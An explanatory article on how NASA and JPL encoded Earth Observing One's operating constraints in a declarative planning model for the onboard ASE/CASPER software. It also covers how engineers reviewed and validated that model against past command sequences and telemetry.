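# Declarative models and model review as a safety process for autonomous spacecraft

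## Autonomous spacecraft, flight rules and the Earth Observing One agent

An autonomous spacecraft carries software that plans its activities and issues the commands for them without step-by-step instructions from Earth. On most missions, engineers write and check the commands before transmitting them. When software does the planning, no engineer sees the final commands before the spacecraft acts on them, and a bad command can damage an instrument or end a mission. One way to deal with this risk is to write the spacecraft's operating limits into a declarative model, a set of statements about what must be true, and have a general planning program produce only plans that satisfy the model. Engineers cannot review every plan the program might produce over the coming years, but they can read, correct and test the model before they give the software control. The best documented case is the Autonomous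 Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and its partners flew on the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) from 2003.

### How a ground team commands a spacecraft

Operators usually control a spacecraft with a sequence, a list of commands that each have a set time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes a large and highly skilled operations team that builds each sequence to meet every known operating constraint. The spacecraft then steps through the list.

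*Mission Operations with Autonomy* (Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how EO-1 worked this way in its first years. The U.S. Geological Survey collected requests for images. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center predicted the orbit about a week ahead to work out when targets and ground stations would come into view. Many targets were visible in each 90-minute orbit, but operating limits allowed only one or two images, so the science and engineering teams met every week to choose among them. A mission planner then added the steps each image required: a turn to the target and back, commands to adjust the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, and radio contacts to empty the data recorder before it filled up. A scheduling program flagged clashes between these steps, and the planner resolved them by hand. Operators sent up one day's commands at a time, as late as they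 reasonably could, because fresh orbit predictions were more accurate and a loaded sequence was hard to change.

Much of the checking concerns flight rules, which are operating limits that a spacecraft's engineers write down and that commands to it must never violate. Tran, Chien and colleagues report in *Safe Agents in Space* that EO-1 had a flight rule against leaving Hyperion, a camera that records 220 bands of the spectrum, on for longer than 19 minutes, because of heat. According to JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation of a program that checks sequences, the laboratory's flight rules typically cover problems that engineers found in development and did not fully fix, quirks of the design, and other known ways they do not want to operate the craft. Some protect efficiency more than hardware. A mission can have hundreds or thousands of flight rules, too many for people to check by hand in the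 time they have to plan a load of commands.

Fault protection backs up the flight rules. It is part of the flight software, the conventional low-level software that controls the spacecraft and receives all commands. It rejects dangerous commands and puts the spacecraft in a safe state when something has already gone wrong. If a sequence on EO-1 would point the imaging instruments at the sun, fault protection aborts the turn. If a sequence would drain power to an unsafe level, fault protection switches off the science instruments and other non-essential equipment and turns the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. This second response is an example of safe mode, a stable condition in which the spacecraft stops its normal work and waits for engineers to assess it. Safe mode protects the hardware, but recovery can be slow. When NASA's Deep Space One probe entered safe mode on 6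 May 1999, the team needed about a week to recover it fully.

A spacecraft with fault protection still needs flight rules. *Command Errors*, an online page about spacecraft commanding, lists mistakes that fault protection cannot catch, such as wrong inputs to a manoeuvre and wrong timings for an observation. Tran and colleagues, who worked with EO-1's fault protection, did not consider it foolproof either. They wanted never to command the satellite into a hazardous situation, even if they believed fault protection would rescue it. An onboard planner therefore has to respect the operating limits itself.

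### Why some missions plan onboard

A ground team can send commands to a spacecraft only while in contact with it. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives eight ten-minute contacts a day as typical for a satellite in low orbit, or 80 minutes in total. Some deep-space missions make contact once a week, or once in several weeks. Even during a contact, engineers see little of the spacecraft's condition because storage and radio bandwidth limit how many measurements it can report.

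The larger delay on EO-1 was on the ground. After the satellite took an image, scientists waited for the next high-rate downlink, then often several more days for ground stations to deliver the data on tape. If the image showed a forest fire, the request for a second image went to the next weekly meeting. If operators had already loaded the sequence, Rabideau and colleagues considered a change difficult and usually not worth the risk. This schedule was poorly suited to unpredictable events such as fires, floods, eruptions and the break-up of sea ice. It was also poorly suited to eruptions on Jupiter's moon Io and jets from a comet, which the same researchers were considering for later missions.

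With the planner onboard, EO-1 can respond to what it observes without waiting for instructions from the ground. For example, it photographs Mount Etna, and onboard image-analysis software finds hot pixels that indicate fresh lava. The software issues a goal to observe the volcano again, and the planner rearranges the coming activities to make room for it. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, this reduces reaction time from several days to several hours. Replanning takes only minutes, so much of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for the satellite to pass over the target again.

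Onboard image analysis also has routine uses, such as detecting clouds, which cover more than half of the Earth's surface in the middle latitudes at any moment. JPL estimates that discarding cloudy images onboard and choosing other targets doubles the number of usable images.

### Declarative models and procedural code

Someone cooking dinner for guests could write the work down as a list of steps: chicken into the oven at half past five, chicken out and pie in at half past six, pie out at seven. This list is procedural. The cook can follow it exactly, but the limits are only implicit in the times, so a reader cannot tell that the oven holds only one dish. Adding a third dish means working out a new list. The cook could instead write down what must be true: the chicken needs an hour, the pie needs half an hour, the oven holds one dish, and dinner is at seven. These statements are declarative.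 A person or program has to find an order that satisfies them, but they still hold when the menu changes.

The EO-1 satellite should turn only while its instrument covers are closed, because a turn with open covers could expose the instruments to the sun. In procedural code, which states step by step what to do, a programmer puts the command to close the covers before the turn in each script that contains one, or adds a test that they are closed. In a declarative model, an engineer states once that a turn requires closed covers, and the planner has to satisfy that requirement in every plan, including plans for combinations of targets that nobody foresaw. A reviewer who knows the instruments can check the statement without reading the planner's code.

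The benefit depends on the statements being correct. If an engineer enters Hyperion's limit as 29 minutes instead of 19, the resulting plans will satisfy the model but may overheat the camera. This mismatch between the model and the spacecraft is a modelling error, not a programming fault, and much of the review process exists to find such errors.

### The Remote Agent of 1999

Before EO-1, NASA had tested a planner of this general type on Deep Space One, in May 1999. The spacecraft carried the Remote Agent, which combined a planner, a program to execute the plans, and Livingstone, a system that diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model. Operators gave the Remote Agent goals to reach within a period of time, and the software contained the operating rules and worked out the commands. The main test began on 17 May and ran well until the next morning, when the Remote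 Agent failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. Two threads of the executing program were each waiting for the other, which was a programming fault rather than an error in the planner's model. According to Nayak and colleagues, the fault had never appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The team stopped the test with about 70 per cent of its objectives met, wrote a new six-hour scenario and completed the rest that Friday. The Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for about 48 hours in total (Chien, 2022, *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*), which was long enough to demonstrate the idea but too short to establish how such software behaves in routine service.

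### Earth Observing One and its agent

The longer trial took place on EO-1, which NASA launched on 21 November 2000 into an orbit 705 km high for a one-year mission to test new instruments for observing land. It carried two cameras, Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager. By the time the JPL team joined the EO-1 team in the fall of 2002, the satellite had met its original goals. This made it more acceptable to try unproven software on it, although NASA had spent over $100 million on the spacecraft.

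ASE has three layers, which differ mainly in how quickly they must respond:

| Layer | Time scale | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER, the planner | Tens of minutes | Schedules activities within the spacecraft's limits | Mostly declarative model |
| SCL, the executive | Seconds | Turns planned activities into commands and checks them as they run | Scripts, rules and a database of current states |
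| Flight software | Fastest | Controls the hardware and provides fault protection | Program code in C |

CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) starts with a plan that may be faulty and repairs it. It looks for conflicts, which are places where the plan violates a constraint of the model. Suppose two observations together need more power than the satellite has available at the time. CASPER detects the conflict and picks a change that might remove it, such as moving or deleting one observation. It then checks the plan again, since a change may create new conflicts, and repeats the process until none remain. Its modelling language is general, so engineers can use the same program for a different spacecraft by giving it a different model.

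SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) receives each activity shortly before it starts and runs the scripts that issue the commands. Before sending a command, it checks that the satellite's current state meets the command's requirements, and afterwards it checks that the command took effect. The flight software receives these commands through the same kind of interface as commands from the ground. Operators could use the flight software bridge, a connecting program, to block everything from ASE or to shut ASE down.

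Chien and colleagues explain the division by how quickly each layer must respond. Control loops and fault protection must react very rapidly, so programmers wrote them directly in C. SCL must act within seconds and carry out many procedures. Only CASPER has time to search for a plan that satisfies a declarative model. ASE is thus a declarative planner on top of much procedural code, and its engineers put safety checks into every layer where feasible.

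EO-1 had two processors of about 8 MIPS (million instructions per second) each, at a time when a desktop computer managed 2,000 to 3,000. ASE ran on the data recorder's processor to stay off the main spacecraft processor, and had about 4 MIPS available. A week of operations contained about 100 science observations, which expanded into roughly 7,800 activities. Planning the full week in detail would have taken about 224 MB of memory, but CASPER, the planner, had only 32 MB, so it planned about six hours ahead in detail and kept the rest of the week in outline.

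These limits also affected the model. JPL's engineers restricted it to a handful of resources so that CASPER could finish a plan in tens of minutes. They also left out some tasks that were handled on the ground. Ground software calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and uploaded the results as a table. The ground team managed the momentum of the wheels, which was unusually complicated because EO-1 had three wheels rather than four. Reviewing the model therefore covered most but not all of the satellite's operating constraints.

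Tran and colleagues define agent safety as "ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft". By this narrow, practical definition, a plan that overheats Hyperion is unsafe even if it yields an excellent image, while one that photographs the wrong volcano is safe even though it wastes an orbit. Reviewers can therefore look specifically for ways a command could harm the hardware.

### The operating record

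The team gave ASE control gradually. In July 2003 engineers ran the software on a ground workstation, captured the commands it produced and added them to the ordinary daily upload. They loaded the software onto the satellite in August, and in October it took a calibration image. The first autonomous science observations followed in January 2004. A complete run included turning the satellite, taking the image, turning back, transmitting the data and erasing the recording. This took several hours, but contacts lasted only ten minutes, so the operators could not watch most of it. At first they monitored only the critical part, when the satellite collected data, and later they let the whole sequence run unobserved.

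By May 2004 ASE had passed its formal validation, which consisted of four kinds of experiment performed five times each. In November 2004 the mission adopted it as its primary operations system. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, compare the work before and after. Part of the change took place on the ground, where the team used ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER:

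| Task | Before ASE | With ASE |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking science targets | Staff, by hand | Staff, by hand |
| Selecting targets that fit the limits | Staff, by hand | ASPEN |
| Scheduling turns and downlinks | Staff, by hand | ASPEN |
| Content of the upload | Detailed commands | Goals |
| Rescheduling after a new finding | Staff, then a new upload | CASPER, with no upload |

The mission's yearly cost fell from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, and JPL attributes about $1 million a year of this reduction to ASE. The $1.6 million may have been a budget rather than a final account, because JPL's count of observations in the same report stops in August 2005, before fiscal year 2006 began. The split between ASE and other savings is also the developers' own estimate. Still, a saving of some size is easy to believe, since the table shows that the software took over several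 tasks that had occupied staff every week.

ASE was planned as a six-month experiment, Chien recalls, but it remained the primary operations software until 2017. Over those years, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a summary by the project's own teams, the satellite acquired over 67,000 images and ASE issued about three million commands. The planning system controlled every activity except manoeuvres and orbit burns. It reserved time for those, and specialists on the ground wrote the exact commands. Anomalies occurred, several of them caused by errors in the model, but none ended the mission. EO-1 ran out of fuel, and operators switched it off on 30 March 2017, according to NASA's *The Little Satellite That Could*.

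## How spacecraft constraints are written as a declarative model

CASPER reads EO-1's operating constraints from a model, a set of plain-text files that engineers write in the language of ASPEN, the ground planner on which JPL based CASPER. In *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning*, Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues (1998) describe the language and a first model of the satellite, which they wrote before its launch. The model that flew from 2003 was more detailed but used the same kinds of statement.

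### Activities and parameters

An activity is the planner's unit of action, such as taking an image, opening a cover or turning the satellite. Every activity has a start time, an end time and a duration. An engineer can fix the duration at one value or give a range, and a range leaves the planner more ways to fit the activity in. The main activity in the 1998 model was taking an image with the Advanced Land Imager, one of the satellite's two cameras. In simplified form, its description looks like this:

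| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 1 to 60 seconds |
| Processor | Exclusive use |
| Solar-array power | 80 units |
| Camera aperture | Must be open |
| Before the image | Solar array reaches a fixed position 100 to 300 seconds before the start |
| After the image | Solar array begins to track the sun again 16 seconds after the end |

The description gives the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet, without a start time or a list of steps. The planner has to find times that meet those conditions.

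Parameters hold the values that differ from one use of an activity to the next. A parameter can be a number, a piece of text, a true-or-false value or an item from a fixed list, and the engineer can limit the permitted values. The imager's mode, for instance, can only be "data", "idle", "standby" or "off". One activity can pass parameters to another. The 1998 model has one activity for changing the solar array's mode, and the image activity uses it twice, once with the value "fixed" and once with "tracking". Because the mode is a parameter, the engineers did not have to write a separate activity for each mode.

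An activity can also include the name of a spacecraft command. Once ASPEN finishes a plan, it writes out these commands with their times. The planner therefore produces the timed list that a ground team would otherwise compile by hand, and the list is not part of the model.

### Reservations on resources and states

A reservation is an activity's claim on a resource or its requirement on a spacecraft state. The planner combines all the reservations in a plan to predict how each resource and state will change, and each of these predictions is a timeline. The language has four types of resource:

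| Type | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One activity at a time | Camera, star tracker |
| Concurrency | One activity at a time, and only after something has made the resource available | Radio pass over a ground station |
| Non-depletable | Several activities share it, and each gives back its share when it ends | Solar power |
| Depletable | The amount used stays used until another activity replenishes it, if any can | Battery energy, recorder memory, fuel |

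ASPEN's programmers had not yet implemented the concurrency type in 1998.

For solar power, the constraint is that total use never exceeds capacity. If u₁(t), u₂(t) and so on are the amounts that the activities draw at time t, and C is the capacity, then

u₁(t) + u₂(t) + … ≤ C for every time t in the plan.

Suppose the solar array supplies 600 watts and each activity draws 80. Seven activities can run at once, since they draw 560 watts. An eighth would bring the total to 640, which is a conflict.

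For the recorder, the sum is the data stored at the start, plus everything written since, minus everything erased since, and it must stay within the recorder's capacity at every moment. An image taken hours ago still counts until an activity erases it.

A state variable represents the condition of a device, such as whether a cover is open or closed. At any time, it has exactly one value from a list of possible values. An activity can change the value or require a particular one. If an activity requires state s to have value v, then s(t) = v must hold for every t from the activity's start to its end. For example, if taking an image requires an open cover, closing the cover halfway through violates the constraint. If the cover is closed beforehand, the planner has to add an activity that opens it.

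Engineers can also restrict how a state changes. In the 1998 model, the Advanced Land Imager must go from "off" to "idle" to "standby" to "data", and return through the same steps. A plan that switches it directly from "off" to "data" has a conflict. The planner must insert the intermediate changes, even though the image activity contains no start-up procedure.

The same notation can represent facts about the outside world. An input file lists when a ground station is in view of the satellite, and the model converts these times into a state variable with the values "in" and "out". The planner then schedules radio contacts only when the value is "in". Sherwood and colleagues treated cloud cover and the angle of the sun over a target similarly.

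### Temporal constraints and decompositions

A temporal constraint relates the start or end of one activity to the start or end of another. The 1998 language has six kinds. Four of them require an activity to start before, start after, end before or end after a given point. The other two require an activity to contain another or to lie within it. All six take ranges of time. The first condition on the solar array in the image activity is

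100 ≤ start of image − end of array movement ≤ 300 (in seconds).

If the image starts at 10:00:00, the array must therefore reach its fixed position between 9:55:00 and 9:58:20. If the image lasts 24 seconds, the array begins to track the sun again at 10:00:40. When the planner moves the image by an hour, these times move with it and nobody has to recalculate them.

A decomposition breaks a large activity into smaller ones. If a plan includes the large activity, it must also include all the smaller ones, and each must take place within the large activity's time span. An engineer can add temporal constraints between the smaller activities. In the flight model, for example, a camera calibration consists of starting the instrument and stopping it after a set interval.

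A decomposition always creates new activities, whereas any suitable activity already in the plan can satisfy a temporal constraint. If two activities each need a heater on beforehand, temporal constraints let them share one command to switch it on, while decompositions give each activity its own command. For the image activity, Sherwood and colleagues chose temporal constraints because the timing of the preparations was tight. They point out that a spacecraft has no single correct model, since the language allows several ways to represent the same information. A reviewer therefore has to work out which plans a model permits rather than compare it with a standard version.

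Taking one image in the 1998 model involves 14 kinds of activity, including the preparations and the steps that follow. The image takes 24 seconds, but the constraints cover the time from five minutes before it to one minute after. The whole satellite model is about 700 lines long, including comments. Rob Sherwood, an engineer who did not know the internal workings of the planning software, wrote it in three weeks from information about the spacecraft. This is some evidence that people who know the satellite can write a model, and presumably read one, without studying the search code. But Sherwood worked alongside ASPEN's developers, so an engineer without their help might have needed longer.

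### The model and the engine

The engine is the program that reads the model and searches for a plan. It contains general procedures for adding up resources, comparing times and removing conflicts, but the facts about a particular spacecraft are in the model. ASPEN loads the model when it starts, so engineers can change a limit without recompiling the program.

With a declarative model, an engineer can correct a wrong number without changing the search code. For example, sources differ on how much data one EO-1 image contains. Rabideau and colleagues give about 5 gigabits for a typical scene, while *Safe Agents in Space* gives over 20. A 45-gigabit recorder can hold nine images at the first figure, but only two at the second, before the satellite has to send data down and erase it. A planner misses chances to take images if its figure is too high and overfills the recorder if the figure is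 too low.

JPL could also use the engine for unrelated work. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* lists other applications of ASPEN and CASPER, including an Antarctic mapping mission and a system for exploring with several rovers. By the time of ASE, the planner, CASPER, and the executive, SCL, were both mature programs. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* reports that most of the development effort for ASE went into the two models that adapted these programs to the satellite.

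The developers had to shrink the CASPER engine from 12 MB to 5 MB so that it would fit in the available memory and operators could upload it during short ground contacts. They replaced some standard data structures with simpler, slower ones that required less code, and removed parts of the engine that ASE did not need.

Some of these removals limited what the planner could do. The developers removed the functions that compare valid plans and look for a better one, so in flight CASPER looked for a plan without conflicts rather than the best plan. They also removed support for unusually complex states and resources, which narrowed what engineers could express in the flight model. They kept only one of ASPEN's several search methods, the repair method.

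The engine also contains heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to change next and are separate from the constraints. A poor heuristic can make the planner slow or cause it to give up a valuable image. It should not cause the planner to accept a plan that violates the model, because the planner continues until it finds no more conflicts. A reviewer concerned with safety can therefore spend more time on the constraints than on the heuristics.

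### Iterative repair

The repair process described in the previous section is called iterative repair. CASPER can change a plan in five ways: by moving an activity, adding one, removing one, expanding one into its detailed parts, or collapsing the parts back into a single outline activity.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for several new observations that together need more memory than the solid state recorder has free. CASPER first identifies all the conflicts and selects one, in this case the shortage of memory. It could resolve the shortage by adding an activity that frees memory, removing an observation, or moving one, and it chooses to move one. It then selects an observation that uses the recorder, finds a start time at which the shortage disappears, and moves the observation there. Then it checks for conflicts again.

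The published example has no figures, so the following numbers are invented. The recorder can hold 40 gigabits and already contains 20. Scientists request three images of 10 gigabits each, at 9:00, 10:30 and 12:00. During a radio contact at 13:00, the spacecraft will transmit 30 gigabits and erase them from the recorder by 13:10. After the second image the recorder is exactly full, which the constraint allows. The third image would bring the total to 50 gigabits, so the plan has a conflict from 12:00 until 13:10.

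The third target is a glacier in the far north that comes into view again on the next orbit, at 13:30. CASPER moves the image to that time. By then the recorder has dropped to 10 gigabits, and the image raises it to 20. But the plan already contained a camera calibration from 13:25 to 13:35 that requires a closed cover, while the image requires an open one. The move has removed one conflict and created another, so CASPER makes a second repair:

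| Stage | Change | Highest recorder level | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request | None | 50 of 40 gigabits | 1, recorder memory |
| First repair | Image moves from 12:00 to 13:30 | 40 of 40 gigabits | 1, camera cover |
| Second repair | Calibration moves from 13:25 to 14:15 | 40 of 40 gigabits | 0 |

Real plans begin with more conflicts than this. When Sherwood and colleagues added three images at random times to a schedule for EO-1, they got 34 conflicts, because each image depends on many other activities and states. ASPEN resolved all of them in 1.54 seconds on a late-1990s workstation. The same kind of work took far longer on the satellite's slow processor.

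Iterative repair is a local search, so it considers changes to the current plan instead of working through all possible plans. This makes it fast, but it can get stuck. For instance, moving one activity might create a conflict with a second, and moving the second might bring back the original conflict. CASPER may therefore fail to find a valid plan even when one exists. Because it can also remove activities, it can often get unstuck by giving up an image, which loses scientific data but does not endanger the satellite.

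CASPER recorded each repair in its telemetry, the measurements that the satellite sends to the ground. The record included the number of conflicts before and after the repair, the type of conflict, the repair method and the activity that CASPER changed. Each packet had room for only 248 bytes, and CASPER produced about one a minute, so the record included the choice CASPER made but not the alternatives. Engineers who needed the alternatives could download log files. They could usually use the telemetry to reproduce a flight decision on a ground computer if they could recreate the planner's starting conditions.

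The repair method also helps when the satellite departs from the plan. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) proposed it in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, partly because activities can finish early or late and can use more or less of a resource than predicted. On EO-1, the cameras sometimes recorded for several seconds too long because the processor was busy, which filled more of the recorder than planned. CASPER compared its timelines with the satellite's actual state and replaced the predicted amount of free memory with the measured one. If the new value caused a conflict later in the plan, CASPER could repair it like any other.

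### Scripts, rules and the state database in SCL

A CASPER activity can require tens or hundreds of commands. SCL, the executive, issues them using scripts, rules and a database. Scripts are procedures in an English-like notation that send commands, wait and check results. Each rule pairs a condition with a script, which SCL runs when the satellite's data meet the condition. The database has a record of the current value of each sensor reading, resource and device mode.

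As Cichy and colleagues explain, SCL has a more detailed model of the satellite than CASPER but generally does not predict how states and resources will change. For example, SCL can check whether the recorder has enough free memory now, while CASPER has to predict whether it will have enough at 13:30, after two more images and a radio contact.

This difference helps explain why *Safe Agents in Space* describes only the planner's representation as "mostly declarative". SCL does not have time to search for an arrangement of activities, so a programmer works out the order of commands in advance and writes it into a script. Operators can also set a script to run at a fixed time, which is equivalent to traditional spacecraft commanding. SCL's rules are closer to a declarative model, since each one applies whenever its condition is true rather than at a fixed place in a sequence.

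CASPER's models are also mostly, but not entirely, declarative. For example, a decomposition that starts an instrument, waits a set number of seconds and stops it is a short procedure, even though the engineer writes it as a set of constraints.

### What the model left out

A plan without conflicts satisfies the constraints in the model but may violate others, some of which the ground team handled. CASPER took overflight times and pointing directions from the ground team's table and could not calculate the orbit. An error in the table could therefore make the spacecraft photograph the wrong place even though its plan satisfied the model.

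The ground team also managed the momentum of the satellite's wheels, which was harder to separate from planning. Rabideau and colleagues explain that a wheel is less steady when it changes direction and may shake the camera while it takes an image. The ground team therefore set the wheels spinning before a group of images, at a speed that would keep them from reversing, and brought them back to zero afterwards. The correct settings depended on the satellite's earlier orientation and wheel speeds, so settings from the ground could become wrong if an onboard planner changed the order of the images.

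The engineers solved this with two simplifying assumptions. The satellite would always return to pointing straight down after an image, and it would set its wheels before each image and reset them afterwards. Every turn to a target would then begin from the same condition, so the settings from the ground would be correct whatever order the images were taken in. This added some unnecessary turns and wheel commands, but the engineers did not expect them to matter much. The assumptions also made the model easier to check, because a reviewer could confirm that the satellite returned to the same position after each image and did not have to follow the wheel speeds through a whole day.

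Power was also difficult to represent. Sherwood and colleagues explain that EO-1 used its solar array in sunlight, its battery in the Earth's shadow and both in partial light, and that the battery charged and discharged in complicated cycles. ASPEN could not easily express these interactions in 1998. It also treated every quantity as constant within each unit of time, so its plans could only approximate quantities that changed continuously.

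Their model had 14 resources and 10 state variables. They left out devices that drew constant power and did not interact with any activity, and included their power use in the starting conditions. The flight team reduced the resources further, to a handful, so that CASPER could plan quickly enough. The timelines that CASPER compared with the real satellite covered mainly the cameras and the recorder, including the recorder's free memory and number of files.

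Observations became more detailed even as the number of resources fell. An observation in the flight model consisted of more than 78 activities, so CASPER planned only the near future in detail. It planned the rest of the week in outline, subject only to simple constraints such as one observation per orbit. As time passed, CASPER planned new observations in detail and deleted the old ones.

Accounts differ on how far ahead the detailed part reached. Early in 2004, Tran and colleagues described 24 hours as planned for the next version of the software, while *Safe Agents in Space*, published later that year, describes it as already in use. Other accounts give about six hours. Limited memory may explain the shorter figure. If a week in detail takes 224 MB, one day takes 32 MB, which was all the memory CASPER had.

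Because of this arrangement, the week's plan could have no conflicts on Monday even though Friday's details were still incomplete. CASPER would have checked that Friday's observations fell on different orbits, but not yet every cover, recorder mode and wheel command. Any conflicts among those details would appear only as Friday approached.

### The Remote Agent's planning language

The Remote Agent, which flew on Deep Space One in 1999, also kept its model separate from its search engine. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) call this approach model-based programming and argue for it mainly on the basis of cost. Programmers of conventional flight software have to think through how all the parts of a spacecraft interact, and they repeat this work for every mission because most spacecraft are one of a kind. If they instead describe the parts in a model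 and let the software reason about the interactions, they can reuse much of that description.

*Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) describes the planner's language. The language represents activities and states in the same way, whereas ASPEN separates them. Each state variable has a timeline, which the planner fills with tokens. A token is an interval that contains one procedure. For example, firing the engine is a token on the engine's timeline, and keeping the spacecraft pointed in a certain direction is a token on its orientation timeline.

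Engineers write the constraints as compatibilities, which specify the other tokens that must come before, after or during a given token. To fire the engine in direction B, for example, the spacecraft must point in direction B throughout the firing:

start of pointing ≤ start of firing, and end of firing ≤ end of pointing.

In ASPEN, an engineer would express the same condition as a reservation that requires a state. A compatibility can also list several alternatives, and the planner has to satisfy only one of them. The Remote Agent used special tokens to represent demands for power. The total demand from overlapping tokens could not exceed the available power, which is the same rule ASPEN applies to a non-depletable resource.

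The two planners differ more in how they search. CASPER repairs a faulty plan, while the Remote Agent's planner started with an incomplete plan and added to it, for example by finding a place for a token or by adding the tokens that a compatibility required. Jónsson and colleagues prove that their procedure is complete, meaning it can find a valid plan whenever one exists, given enough time. CASPER's local search has no such guarantee. The proof covers only the search, so a complete planner with a wrong limit in its model still produces wrong plans. In practice, the Remote Agent needed heuristics to find plans quickly enough.

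CASPER gave each activity a definite start time and repaired the plan if events did not match it. The Remote Agent could leave a range of possible start and end times, and its executive chose the actual times during the flight, so a delay within the range did not break the plan. The Remote Agent's planner also produced a separate plan for each period, whereas CASPER continuously revised a single plan.

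Neither planner's model contained all the knowledge the planner needed. CASPER looked up the direction of each turn in a table supplied from the ground. The Remote Agent's planner queried other onboard programs, which its developers called planning experts, for information from systems such as attitude control.

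## Building the model from operations documents and past commands

Knowledge engineering is the work of extracting a spacecraft's constraints from documents, data and experts and encoding them in a model written in a planning language. The JPL team did this for a satellite that other people had built and had operated for about two years before JPL joined them, so the team could draw on written procedures, experienced operators and a long record of commands that had worked.

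### From a new goal to a first draft

According to Cichy and colleagues, the team modeled the satellite in rounds, each beginning with a new goal for ASE. The earliest goals were simple, such as calibrating an instrument. As the team learned more about the satellite, it moved on to science observations, downlinks and turns.

For each goal, the team first identified the activities involved, mainly from reports on past science requests. These reports helped because they covered the whole job, including calibrations that an engineer thinking only about taking a picture might have left out. EO-1 took calibration data before and after each image, and a typical request used both Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager.

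The team then looked for constraints on those activities, starting with the mission's formal operations document. It contained the 19-minute limit on Hyperion, for example, and a 60-minute limit on the Advanced Land Imager. To encode such a limit, the modeller has to turn a sentence about an instrument into a relation between activities. In the CASPER model, using an instrument breaks down into one activity that turns it on and another that turns it off, with a maximum time between them. For Hyperion,

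time of turning off − time of turning on ≤ 1,140 seconds.

The operators also supplied spreadsheets of timing constraints. Many of these concerned downlinks, which operators often schedule relative to when a ground station acquires and loses the satellite's signal. A modeller can copy such an entry almost directly into the model as a temporal constraint.

Finally, the team consulted the lists of fault monitors, which are flight software tasks that compare a measurement, such as a temperature, with expected thresholds. The team reasoned that acceptable operations should not trip a monitor, so plans should stay within these thresholds. But a plan that trips no monitor may still be harmful, because fault protection does not cover every hazard.

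Some quantities need a formula instead of a single limit. Chien, Tran and colleagues (2010), in *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints*, calculate the data from an image as a base amount plus a fixed rate multiplied by the image's duration:

data = b + r × duration.

Documents alone may not give reliable values for b and r, since sources disagree about how much data one image contains. Measurements from the satellite can settle the disagreement. Suppose a 10-second image filled 5 gigabits of the recorder and a 20-second image filled 8 (these numbers are invented). The extra 10 seconds added 3 gigabits, so r is 0.3 gigabits per second and b is 2 gigabits.

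### Comparing CASPER's commands with the ground team's

Once the team had a draft model, CASPER used it to generate command sequences for past science requests. The team chose requests that represented a range of situations the agent might meet in flight. The team then compared each sequence with the one that ground staff had sent for the same request. The ground staff's sequence had already run on the satellite, so it was an example of an acceptable plan. A significant difference could mean that the model contained an error.

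A difference did not prove that the model was wrong, since two acceptable plans can differ, so somebody had to judge each case. Tran and colleagues report that the people who reviewed the comparisons included staff from overall operations, science, the instruments, and guidance and control.

Tran and colleagues and Cichy and colleagues both mention the order of commands as a typical clue. If CASPER orders two commands differently from the ground team, the modeller may have overlooked a constraint on one or both. Part of an EO-1 sequence dated 21 August 2003, shown in Chien's *Practical Planning & Scheduling* (2009), can serve as an example. The ground team presumably produced it, because ASE did not command the satellite from orbit until October. The planner's version in the table is invented.

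| Order | Ground team | CASPER with the draft model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set wheel speeds (16:49:57) | Begin turn to target |
| 2 | Begin turn to target (17:56:57) | Set wheel speeds |
| 3 | Take image | Take image |

Suppose the draft model contains three constraints: the instrument covers must be closed during a turn, the satellite must point at the target while taking the image, and the wheels must be set before the image is taken. CASPER's version satisfies all three, so CASPER finds no conflict. The modeller notices the different order and asks a guidance specialist about it.

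The likely answer is that the wheel settings depend on the satellite's earlier orientation, as Rabideau and colleagues explain, so they may be wrong if the satellite turns first. The modeller adds the missing constraint,

end of wheel setting ≤ start of turn,

and runs CASPER again. The order now matches.

In the ground team's sequence, the turn began 67 minutes after the wheel command. The model needs a minimum gap between the two because EO-1 adjusts its wheel speeds with a magnetic device that acts slowly, but a single sequence cannot show how long that gap must be. Suppose the gaps in other successful sequences range from 40 to 90 minutes. The true minimum is then at most 40 minutes, and it might be 25. The modeller can enter 40, which has worked before, but needs a calculation, a document or a test to justify a shorter gap.

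The comparison can also miss errors. If CASPER had happened to set the wheels first, its sequence would have matched the ground team's even though the model lacked the constraint. The error might then appear months later, when a tighter schedule led CASPER to reverse the order. Wrong limits are even easier to miss. If a modeller enters 29 minutes for Hyperion instead of 19, but no past request kept the camera on for more than 10 minutes, CASPER will produce the same sequences with either number. Using a wide range of past requests helps catch missing constraints, but it helps catch wrong limits only if some of those requests came close to the limit.

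### Comparing telemetry and playing it back

Even if the model leads to the same command sequence, it may predict the commands' effects incorrectly. The EO-1 team therefore also gave JPL the satellite's telemetry from the past requests. JPL's engineers compared it by eye with the telemetry that ASE generated on the ground for the same requests. They also lined up the commands with the real telemetry to see which states changed after each command and when. If, for example, the model assumed that a cover opened within two seconds but the telemetry showed that it took six, the engineers could correct the model.

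The team also developed a way to replay the recorded telemetry into a ground copy of ASE. In an ordinary ground test, a simulator calculates what each command does, so the test is only as good as the assumptions programmed into the simulator. During playback, ASE received the effects that the satellite had recorded, so engineers could see how ASE would have interpreted real readings with real delays.

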